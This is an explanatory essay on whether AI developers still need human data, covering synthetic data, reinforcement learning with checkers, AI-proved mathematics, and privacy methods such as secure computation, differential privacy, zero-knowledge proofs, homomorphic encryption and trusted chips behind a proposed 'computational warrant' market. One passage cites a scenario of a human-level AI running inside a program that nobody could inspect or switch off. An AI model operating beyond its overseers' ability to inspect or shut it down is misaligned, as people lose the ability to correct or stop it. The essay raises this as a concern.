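Researchers still disagree about how well the remedy works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop more data from improving a model, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data can keep errors from growing without limit. These last two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without its errors growing indefinitely.

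### Stretching human text

Developers rarely train a model on its own unfiltered output. More often, they have a model rewrite existing web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text, using more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters, each trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The first kind was web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers. The second was new "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords or outlines.

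| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| Synthetic textbooks only | Notably worse |

A bigger model didn't write better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters. The advantage of synthetic text looked smaller for larger models. The study covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show what happens over many rounds.

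*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a harder test, with only 200 million tokens of real text and unlimited computing power. Simple rewriting made that text as useful as 1.48 times as much real text. Adding generated passages of reasoning raised the figure to 1.80, equivalent to 360 million real tokens. But the additions came from a version of Llama 3, which had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the experiment used. Some of the gain may have come from knowledge in that larger collection.

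Clark is therefore wrong that synthesis fails. It works well as a supplement to human text, and much less well as a replacement.

### Learning from a checker

The methods so far produce more text without finding out whether any of it is correct. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems adds that missing information. One common version works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer software can check. It might be a calculation with a known result, a program that must pass certain tests, or a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.
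2. The model writes several different attempts, say 16.
3. The checker gives each correct attempt a 1 and each wrong one a 0. If four are correct, the average is 0.25.
4. The training software compares each score with the average, which gives +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It adjusts the model to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
5. The process repeats with other problems.

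If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for problems the model solves only some of the time.

In ordinary training, each example is a passage of human writing. Here people supply a problem and a way to check answers, and the model writes the rest of its own training text, which can include thousands of attempts at one problem. The check also keeps mistakes from accumulating as they do in model collapse, because training makes the model less likely to repeat wrong attempts. *SynthSentry* (2026) summarises research in which synthetic data kept improving models when such a check was available.

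In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, in this way without any human-written solutions. Its score on a demanding American high-school mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. The underlying model had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text, so human writing was still necessary at the start, but the improvement didn't require any more of it.

### The mathematics of 2026

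If models could only rearrange what people had written, they would presumably struggle most with unsolved problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by using known methods in a new setting. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work in mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Clark could cite that remark as evidence that models depend on human data.

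On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers solve 63% of the problems completely and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of around three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Most of the 372 results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples.

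Mathematicians who looked at the papers found both old methods and new ideas. One of the most important papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper's stated main contribution is making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from a paper he had co-written in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", but he still called the solutions "deeply creative". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) of "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers".

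Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other famous conjectures. Its key step is a newly constructed equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which mathematicians must now work to understand.

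On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, makes a stronger claim about the zeta function than OpenAI's October result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) places the proof among dozens of solutions that AIs, or people with heavy AI help, found within a few months.

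Human mathematicians, like AI models, build their proofs from earlier mathematics. One could still call this "recompiling," but recombining known methods isn't much of a limit if it can settle a question that experts had failed to answer for 35 years.

Mathematicians supplied an essential input to the models but gained no bargaining power from it, because they had already published it. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that the models learned by "copying the very reasoning that our community made available for free".

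Mathematicians may have more influence over which questions come next. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, worries that good open problems could run short, even though anyone can invent endless bad ones. Choosing a fruitful question still takes judgement, but a mathematician who publishes one can't charge an AI company for trying to answer it.

### What a model can't work out

AI models can do without new human data more easily in mathematics than in most fields. A theorem follows from axioms, so a computer with enough time could in principle find a proof without observing anything. But to learn how often a new drug damages the livers of people over 80, someone has to give them the drug and record what happens.

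Information theory has an exact form of this point, the data-processing inequality. Let *P* be the facts about a population of patients, *D* the records a model learned from, and *S* the synthetic records it generates. If the model's only source of information about the patients is *D*, then

*I*(*P*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*P*; *D*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Generating a million artificial patients from a thousand real ones therefore adds nothing about patients that the thousand records didn't contain. The artificial records may be useful for testing software, or for sharing a dataset more safely, but they can't reveal a side effect that nobody recorded.

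The same applies to sensor readings from jet engines that later failed, or to tax records that show whether people earned more after a training scheme. Public text contains summaries of this data but seldom the individual cases. Clark's phrase "irreducibly real" describes such data well.

Such records can already train useful models. In 2025 Epic, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, worked with Microsoft on models trained on the medical histories of about 118 million patients. The models predicted later diagnoses and hospital stays. This supports Clark's view that the data is valuable. But Epic could assemble the data because thousands of clinics and hospitals already used its software, and patients had no comparable bargaining position.

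AI companies also have private records. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that data about genuine human interactions with AI would become more valuable as generated text filled the web. OpenAI stores tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, as the *New York Times* lawsuit showed, and its users add more every day.

Villalobos and colleagues doubted that AI companies would use private instant messages at scale, because of legal obstacles and because the messages are split among competing companies. Clark's plan is supposed to remove obstacles like these. If it succeeded, AI companies would have to pay for more of their data but would also have much more to buy.

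### Paying experts to write new data

AI companies already pay for human knowledge that they can't find online. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write difficult problems and grade answers. In many fields no program can check an answer, so an expert writes a rubric. A rubric for a legal memo might list the cases a good answer must mention and the mistakes that should lower its score. Another model then applies the rubric to thousands of attempts. This extends automatic checking beyond mathematics, though it is less reliable there.

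In October 2025 Mercor said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. That is over $500 million a year, about nine times the reported price of Google's deal for Reddit's entire archive. The comparison is rough because Mercor serves several AI companies, but it suggests that these companies value newly commissioned work more than a huge archive of old conversations.

This market is good evidence that human input is still scarce, but it gives the people who provide that input only modest power. Experts sell their work once, and the buyer can keep using it. If one lawyer refuses a job, the buyer can usually hire another. There are also few large buyers, and The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* reports that Mercor's growth depends on them. A professional association could bargain harder than its members can separately, but only as long as AI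 companies need its members' help.

### Data at the moment of use

A finished model also needs information to answer particular questions. Whether a patient can safely take a drug may depend on a kidney test from this morning, which no training data could have included. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects the idea that AI has used up all the data, arguing that its use of data is becoming more contextual and private. An AI agent that handles a company's accounts needs that company's invoices, emails and bank records, including the new ones each month.

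The holder of constantly changing data has more control than the seller of an archive, because yesterday's copy soon loses much of its value. But a hospital that refuses an AI company access to its data loses help with diagnosis, and the company loses only one customer among thousands. Hospitals would do better if they negotiated together and could switch easily between rival models.

Data holders have the most leverage when they have current or unusual records of the real world, as hospitals, public agencies and manufacturers do. They have even more if they act as a group and haven't already given copies away. People who write public text have much less leverage unless courts give it to them, because developers already have their work and can rewrite it to produce more training data.

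This power is narrower than Clark suggests. Hospitals could use it to decide how AI companies work with medical records, and governments could do the same for tax or school records. They couldn't use it to stop a company from building a model that proves theorems, writes software or breaks into computer networks, since developers can improve those skills with automatic checkers and more computing power. Even in medicine, this power would last only if AI companies could use the records without taking a copy.

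## How can anyone compute on data without seeing it?

Clark wants companies to use records without taking a copy, so that they have to keep coming back for permission. To bring this about, he proposes that those who hold data should not compute on it. He calls this a separation of powers for computation, after constitutions that divide power between a legislature, a government and courts. His slogan in Isolarii's memo, "a public architecture for private information", reverses his complaint that Google built a private system on top of public web pages. He wants open infrastructure through which people with permission can compute on records that stay secret.

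A hospital can let a company use its records without copying them by running the company's program on its own machines and sending back only the results. This needs no new mathematics, but the hospital then both holds the data and computes on it, which breaks Clark's rule, and the company has to hand over its program. To separate the two jobs, the company must compute on records it can't read. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before computing on it.

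Clark says programmable cryptography "technically enables" the separation. He is right about some jobs, such as counting patients across several hospitals, but the methods are still far too slow for training a large AI model.

### From special-purpose to programmable

The term "programmable cryptography" goes back at least to October 2022, when a co-founder of 0xPARC who writes as gubsheep gave a talk called *ZKPs and "Programmable Cryptography"* at an Ethereum conference. In a later essay, *Programmable Cryptography (Part 1)*, gubsheep described a "generational transition" in cryptographic methods. Older methods each do one job, as a digital signature does when it proves that the holder of a particular key signed a message. The newer methods can run any program, and gubsheep compared the change to the leap from an alarm clock to a computer processor.

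Four methods in the essay matter most for Clark's plan. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about hidden data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Obfuscation scrambles a program so that others can run it without learning how it works. gubsheep judged the first three to be in or close to production, and obfuscation to be "still very theoretical".

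The essay also gives examples of where these methods might lead. One is a store of volunteered genetic data that researchers could query but nobody could open, which is close to what Clark calls a data sanctuary. Another is a human-level AI running inside a program that nobody could inspect or switch off. gubsheep called the technology taken to its limit "at least a little scary", and that prospect is hard to reconcile with Clark's own worry about misaligned AI.

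The political idea is older than the term. In *The Crypto Democracy and the Trustworthy*, Gambs, Ranellucci and Tapp complained that people must blindly trust the companies that gather their data. They proposed a "crypto-democracy" that relied particularly on secure multiparty computation.

### Three hospitals and one total

Suppose three hospitals have 12, 30 and 18 cases of a rare disease. They want to know the total, but none wants to show its own number. They can work modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

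1. Hospital A picks two random numbers, 45 and 80. It then chooses a third, 87, so that the three add up to 212, which becomes 12.
2. Hospitals B and C split their numbers in the same way.
3. Each hospital keeps one of its three shares and sends one to each of the others. A ends up with the first column of the table below, B with the second and C with the third.
4. Each hospital adds up its column and announces the sum.
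5. The three sums add up to 160, which becomes 60, the correct total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's shares | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Hospital B's shares | 61 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Hospital C's shares | 5 | 90 | 23 | 18 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 11 | 92 | 57 | 60 |

Someone who saw both 45 and 80 would still know nothing about A's number, because every count from 0 to 99 matches exactly one possible third share. A faster computer can't break this secrecy, because it doesn't rest on a hard mathematical problem. But anyone who collects all three of A's shares can add them up to get the number. The basic method also assumes that the hospitals follow the steps. Stronger versions can catch a party that cheats during the calculation, but they can't stop a hospital from entering a false count at the start.

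Multiplying secret numbers takes more work. Suppose the parties hold shares of *x* = 6 and *y* = 8. Beforehand, they obtain shares of two random numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, and of their product, *c* = 10. They then reveal only *x* − *a* = 4 and *y* − *b* = 3, which give nothing away as long as nobody knows *a* or *b*. The product is

*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) = 10 + 20 + 6 + 12 = 48.

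Each party can work out its own share of the result, so nobody sees the 48 until they combine their shares. But every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires more messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications to produce one token. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes per token to run a version of Llama with 7 billion parameters. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) names two major drawbacks, the many rounds of communication and the assumption that the parties don't collude.

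### What the answers give away

Now suppose a researcher asks for the total of hospitals A and B alone. The hospitals run the method again and get 42. The researcher subtracts 42 from the first total, 60, and learns that hospital C has 18 cases, even though both calculations were secure. A and B could learn this without the second query by pooling their own numbers and subtracting them from 60. Secure computation hides the inputs during the calculation, but it doesn't stop people from deducing them from the results.

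In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how far an attacker can take this. They considered a database with one secret bit for each person, such as 1 for people with HIV and 0 for everyone else. The attacker can choose any group, ask how many people in it have a 1, and get an answer that is off by at most *E*.

Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then finds a list of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. One of those groups is everyone who has a 1 in the real database but a 0 in the attacker's list. The real count for this group is its size, and the attacker's count is 0. Both counts are within *E* of the answer, so the group has at most 2*E* people. The same reasoning applies to everyone who has a 0 in the database but a 1 in the list, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to 10,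 the attacker gets at least 96% of the bits right.

Nobody can ask about all 2<sup>1000</sup> groups, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of random questions is enough if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. For a million people the square root is 1,000, so answers that are nearly always accurate to within a few dozen could eventually expose almost everyone. The US Census Bureau later tried a reconstruction on its own published tables from 2010 and recovered the exact block, age, sex, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population.

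### Adding noise on purpose

The Census Bureau responded by adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census. This method adds measured random noise to results. It guarantees that any one person's record makes little difference to what comes out. Formally, a randomised method *M* is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every pair of databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and every set *S* of possible results. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.105, so including a patient's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

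For a simple count, the usual method adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, using a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and half the time the published number is within about 7 of the truth. Noise of that size would badly blur a total of 60 cases but hardly affect a total of 60,000. If the hospitals published both totals this way, subtracting one from the other would give 18, plus or minus about 20.

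Someone who could repeat a question hundreds of times could average the noise away, so the people who run the system have to set a budget for ε, which adds up across queries. With a total budget of 0.5, researchers can ask five questions at ε = 0.1, and then the system must stop answering questions about those records. Somebody also has to decide whose questions should get a share of the budget. The parties should generate the noise inside the secure computation, because anyone who adds it afterwards sees the exact total.

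The guarantee covers one patient's record, but hospital C's count of 18 cases has no comparable protection. Hiding a whole hospital's count would take much more noise. A business that wants to hide its sales figures would have the same problem.

Developers can also add noise while they train a model, so that it can't memorise individual records. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained this way with ε of at most 2. Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covered each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone who appeared in many passages had weaker protection.

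### Proving a fact without showing the record

If one organisation holds data and another computes on it, the first needs a way to check that the second ran the program they agreed on. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this. The following example proves knowledge of a secret, using unrealistically small numbers.

Alice's secret is 7. She computes 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, divides it by 23, and publishes the remainder, 13. Anyone can find the 7 by trial and error, but no publicly known method is fast enough on ordinary computers when the numbers are suitably chosen and hundreds of digits long.

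1. Alice picks a random number, 4, and sends 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. Bob, who is checking, replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. Alice works out 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so she can send the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3.
4. Bob checks that 2<sup>3</sup> equals 16 × 13<sup>3</sup> modulo 23. Both come to 8, so he accepts.

The random 4 hides the 7 in Alice's reply. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one of the 11 possible challenges, but not to two, because two answers would reveal the 7. Real systems have so many possible challenges that guessing the right one is practically impossible.

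A zkSNARK, the general-purpose version of a zero-knowledge proof, turns the steps of any program into equations and checks them at random points. The proof is short, and it hides the private inputs from whoever checks it. But whoever makes the proof normally sees all the data, so zero-knowledge proofs alone don't let one party compute on another's data without seeing it.

Most systems also replace Bob's random challenge with the output of a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, so that Alice can make the proof alone. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* discusses practical attacks on it by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov. In their attack on one type of proof system, a cheat designs a program so that a proof of a false statement about it passes the check. The choice of program therefore affects security as well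 as privacy.

Proofs about language models are possible but slow. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The 2025 paper "zkGPT" reports proving a run of GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters, in under 25 seconds. Either delay would be tolerable for an occasional audit, but not for every message to a chatbot.

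Proofs of simple facts take much less computation, and developers have started to use them for age checks, where a website can learn that a visitor is over 18 without seeing a name or date of birth. In August 2026 Daly Barnett argued on Techdirt that such proofs are no "silver bullet" and still put people at risk. A proof is only as reliable as the document behind it, which someone still has to issue. A law can also require a proof for things that people used to do without showing anything.

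### Working on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption comes closest to Clark's slogan, because one party can encrypt its data, send it away, and get back an encrypted answer that only that party can read. A toy version from 2010 shows the principle. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the owner adds it to a small even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

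Two encryptions of 1 might be 710 (7 × 101 + 3) and 409 (4 × 101 + 5). A server that doesn't know the key can add them to get 1,119, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101. Because 8 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1. The server can also multiply them to get 290,390, which leaves a remainder of 15. Because 15 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. With such additions and multiplications, a server can run any program made of yes-or-no steps.

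The small remainders are noise, and they grow from 3 and 5 to 8 when added or 15 when multiplied. Once the noise passes 101, the owner gets wrong answers. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way to reduce the noise, called bootstrapping. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new encrypted version of the data with less noise. This step usually takes the most computation.

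Systems that run language models on encrypted data mostly use a newer scheme called CKKS, which handles approximate decimal numbers and packs tens of thousands of them into one encrypted block. CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so programmers must replace the model's other functions with polynomials. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that these polynomials must become more complex as the range of possible inputs widens. Unusually large numbers inside the model therefore slow the computation.

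In their system, the server can see the length of the user's prompt but can't read the prompt or anything calculated from it. They assume the server follows the rules while trying to learn what it can, and they don't protect the model from its operator. This would suit a hospital that wants to question a company's model about one patient. If several hospitals wanted to combine their encrypted records, they would have to decide who holds the key. They could split it among themselves, but they would again have to trust one another not to collude.

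*SoK*, a survey of the field by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), puts the slowdown at about 10,000-fold, so a one-second job would take nearly three hours. None of the 20 systems it covers ran a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and only a fifth ran a standard model unchanged with the whole prompt encrypted. The table adds two later systems, one from Fan and colleagues and one from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and a third from *Cachemir* (2026). The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and the RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card.

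| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds to read a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens, then 33 seconds per token written |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3, 8 billion | Graphics processor | 97 seconds per token written |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | One H100 | 366 seconds to read 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | One H100 | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens |
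| You and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds to read 128 tokens |

At 33 seconds per token, a 200-word answer would take more than two hours, but the methods are improving quickly. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 295 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight H100s, nearly twelve times as long as You and colleagues needed in November 2026. Small models are already usable. On eight H100s, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters that can sort documents by topic, in about 5 seconds.

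Training a model on encrypted data is less practical than running one. At the single-chip speed in the table, 16,000 H100s would need about 22 years just to read Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens once under encryption, and training takes much more calculation than reading. A company would also gain less from an encrypted model, because it couldn't use the model without the key holders' help.

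Answering questions from a private archive is difficult too, because the system has to find the right documents before the model reads them. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) reviewed designs for this and found that none yet keeps the process confidential from query to answer. Even a perfect design would prevent a company from noticing when a user asks its model for help with a cyberattack, because the company couldn't read the request.

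### The mathematics under attack

The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of a problem called Ring-LWE. An attacker sees many equations in which secret numbers are multiplied by known ones and added up to give a known result. Each result includes a small random error, without which school algebra would easily recover the secret numbers. The "ring" refers to a regular structure that the equations share, which makes encryption faster and more compact.

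On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by AI, that uses this structure to solve some versions of the problem much faster. For a fixed type of structure, the running time grows roughly like *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of the ring, which is far slower growth than cryptographers had counted on. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

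The attack isn't practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimated that breaking even the weakest of the new US encryption standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, though CIRG mentions separate research that sped those up slightly.

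Homomorphic encryption may be more exposed than those standards because the speed-up takes effect as the ring grows. The standards use rings of size 256, 512 or 1,024, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. CKKS typically uses 65,536. CIRG's estimates covered only the standards, so the danger to CKKS is hard to judge. Cryptographers could switch to problems without the ring structure, which have held up better. But CKKS depends on that structure to pack so many numbers together, so an already slow method would become much slower.

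Zero-knowledge proofs may have a more urgent problem. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't say which methods were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected unconfirmed reports that elliptic curves are affected. Many zkSNARKs use elliptic curves, and a serious enough weakness in them would let someone forge proofs. Proof systems that rely only on hash functions would not be affected by it.

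The hospitals' shares don't depend on any of these problems, although the hospitals still need ordinary encryption to send the shares to one another. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This matters more for medical records than for most data, because a person's genome will be just as revealing in 30 years.

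### Programs that hide their own workings

The methods described so far require either that the parties stay online together or that someone hold a key. Obfuscation could remove both requirements. A hospital could publish a scrambled program containing the key and the records, and anyone could run it to get permitted answers but couldn't extract anything else.

*Obfuscation*, a June 2026 post by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, recounts a 2001 proof that programs can't be scrambled perfectly, because a program's code always reveals something beyond its answers. Researchers settled for a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled program came from.

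Cryptographers now know how to do this on reasonable assumptions, but it takes more than λ<sup>10</sup> steps, where λ measures the level of security and is usually at least 100. That is over 10<sup>20</sup> steps, a running time Buterin calls "literally galactic". A month later, his *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) described a faster design. The design relies on much less tested assumptions and is still infeasible, though he thought a few more improvements might make it usable for some purposes.

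Buterin also points out that a scrambled program can't prevent anyone from copying it. If a data sanctuary's program allowed five questions and then stopped, a user could make a fresh copy and ask five more. Something outside the program would have to keep count, and Buterin suggests a blockchain for tasks of this kind.

### Sealed areas on a chip

The method that takes less computation is to decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything it sends to memory. It also computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs a report of that fingerprint with a key built in at the factory. A hospital can use the report to confirm that the machine is running the agreed program before sending the key that decrypts its records.

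The calculation itself runs at nearly normal speed. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100, typical requests to a language model slowed by less than 7%, whereas homomorphic encryption slows computation roughly 10,000-fold. The method also works for large models, and companies already use it. In 2025, WhatsApp began using sealed hardware to let an AI model summarise people's unread messages without showing them to Meta, WhatsApp's owner.

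In exchange, users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that the seal holds. In autumn 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment can break it. They recovered secrets from the protected areas of widely used Intel and AMD processors. In some cases they could also fake the signed report, so an insecure machine could pass the check. The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks.

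That is a serious gap in Clark's plan, which is supposed to protect data from the company that runs the data centre, because that company has physical access to the machines. The risk would be smaller if someone the data's owners trusted ran the machines, or if outsiders could inspect the chips' design. But the separation would then depend on locks, staff and contracts as well as mathematics.

### What works now, and who picks the programs

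| Job | Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and averages across several organisations | Secure multiparty computation, with added noise | In use |
| Proof of a single fact, such as age | Zero-knowledge proof | In use |
| Sorting private documents with a small model | Homomorphic encryption | Takes seconds on expensive hardware |
| Asking a large model about a private record | Trusted execution environment | In use |
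| Training a large model on pooled records | Trusted execution environment | Possible, if the owners trust the hardware and its operator |
| A published program that guards its own secrets | Obfuscation | Infeasible |

The first row covers studies such as one from 2015, in which Estonian researchers used secure multiparty computation to find out whether students who worked during their degrees were less likely to graduate on time. They linked ten million tax records to half a million education records without any organisation seeing the combined data. Employers in Boston have used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing one another their payrolls. Public agencies could do much more of this kind of analysis now.

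Researchers can also do a lot without cryptography. OpenSAFELY, a British system set up in 2020, lets approved researchers analyse the medical records of most patients in England without seeing them. The researchers write their programs using dummy data. The programs then run inside the data centres that already store the records, staff check the results before release, and a public log lists every program that ran. OpenSAFELY breaks Clark's rule because the data stays with the companies that hold it, but it achieves much of what he wants from the rule.

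OpenSAFELY also depends on people to approve projects and check results, as would any system built on Clark's principle. Secure multiparty computation can run a program that computes a total, but it can also run one that prints the first patient's full record. A trained model can memorise parts of its data and later reproduce them for any user. A system that divides storage from computation must therefore also assign a third power, the power to decide which programs may run and how much of the privacy budget each may use.

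Clark's warrants would record what the parties have agreed. But the parties to one agreement can't always tell what it will reveal when combined with others. The request for hospitals A and B's total looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the total for all three is already public. Whoever approves programs must therefore track every earlier answer and be able to refuse the next request. Hospital C would have to trust that reviewer even if it trusted nobody else with its data.

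## What is a computational warrant, and could a market in them work?

Clark wants the people concerned to agree on each use of their data, and he calls such an agreement a computational warrant. Isolarii's memo replaces the usual deal, "you may have access to my data", with "you may use my information to do this particular thing that we have agreed". He also wants a market in these permissions, with "an equitable framework for the validation and acquisition of data". Buyers would need the validation because anyone who earns money from data has a reason to fabricate it.

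Narrow permissions are a good idea, and parts of the idea already work. A market in them is more doubtful, because people who sell permissions one by one have little bargaining power.

### One warrant from request to expiry

Clark's introduction defines the warrant but doesn't set out its steps, so the following sequence is an illustration. A drug company suspects that its new blood thinner harms the livers of people over 80. A data sanctuary, Clark's term for a protected place for data, stores the records of 10,000 people in that age group who take the drug.

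1. The company asks how many of those patients had an abnormal liver test within six months of starting the drug.
2. It names the purpose, a safety study, and submits the exact program it wants to run. A reviewer checks that the program prints only a count, with enough noise to hide any one patient, and subtracts the question from the privacy budget.
3. The patients receive the request. Some answer it themselves, and others have set a rule in advance, such as yes to drug safety and no to marketing. Suppose 6,000 agree.
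4. Computers outside the sanctuary run the program on the 6,000 hidden records and return one number, say 312.
5. A proof comes with the number. It shows that the computers ran the agreed program on the agreed records.
6. The company pays $30,000. The sanctuary keeps $6,000 for its costs, and each patient gets $4.
7. The permission expires after that one run. If the company wants to ask about kidneys, it needs another warrant.

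The 4,000 patients who didn't agree could bias the study. If sicker people refuse more often, 312 in 6,000 will understate the danger. Medical researchers already face this problem, and a system that asks everyone about every study would make it worse.

Expiry also gives limited protection, because the company still knows the answer even though it can't run the program again. The proof covers only the program, so an insurer could run exactly the same one to decide whether to charge elderly patients more. Only a contract or a law can stop the company from putting the answer to another use, because cryptography can't distinguish between purposes. If the agreed use is to train a model, the model is the answer, and the company keeps it after the warrant expires.

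### Search warrants, licences and data-use agreements

The word "warrant" suggests a court's permission to search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires such a warrant to specify the place to be searched and the things to be seized. In a white paper, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2026) argues that police searching a device may look only for evidence of the crime named in the warrant, and need a second warrant to look for anything else. When police search with the owner's consent, the ACLU wants courts to hold them strictly to what the owner agreed to.

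Clark's warrant is closer to a consent search than to a search warrant. A judge can issue a search warrant against the owner's wishes but must first find good reason for it. In a market, the parties only have to agree, and nobody independent checks whether the use is justified.

The history of search warrants also shows how a narrow permission can widen. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) describes geofence warrants, which order a technology company to search every user's location data. Techdirt's Cushing, in *general warrants*, compares them to the open-ended searches that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave a limited victory to Okello Chatrie, a defendant police had found this way. A commercial warrant "to improve our services" would be just as open-ended, and a hurried seller might well sign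 it.

| Permission | Who grants it | What the recipient gets | What limits other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge | The things or files described | Courts can exclude the evidence |
| Licence | The owner | Usually a copy | The owner can sue |
| Data-use agreement | The institution with the records | A copy, often without names | A contract |
| Computational warrant | The person or institution concerned | An answer | Cryptography before the answer, a contract after it |

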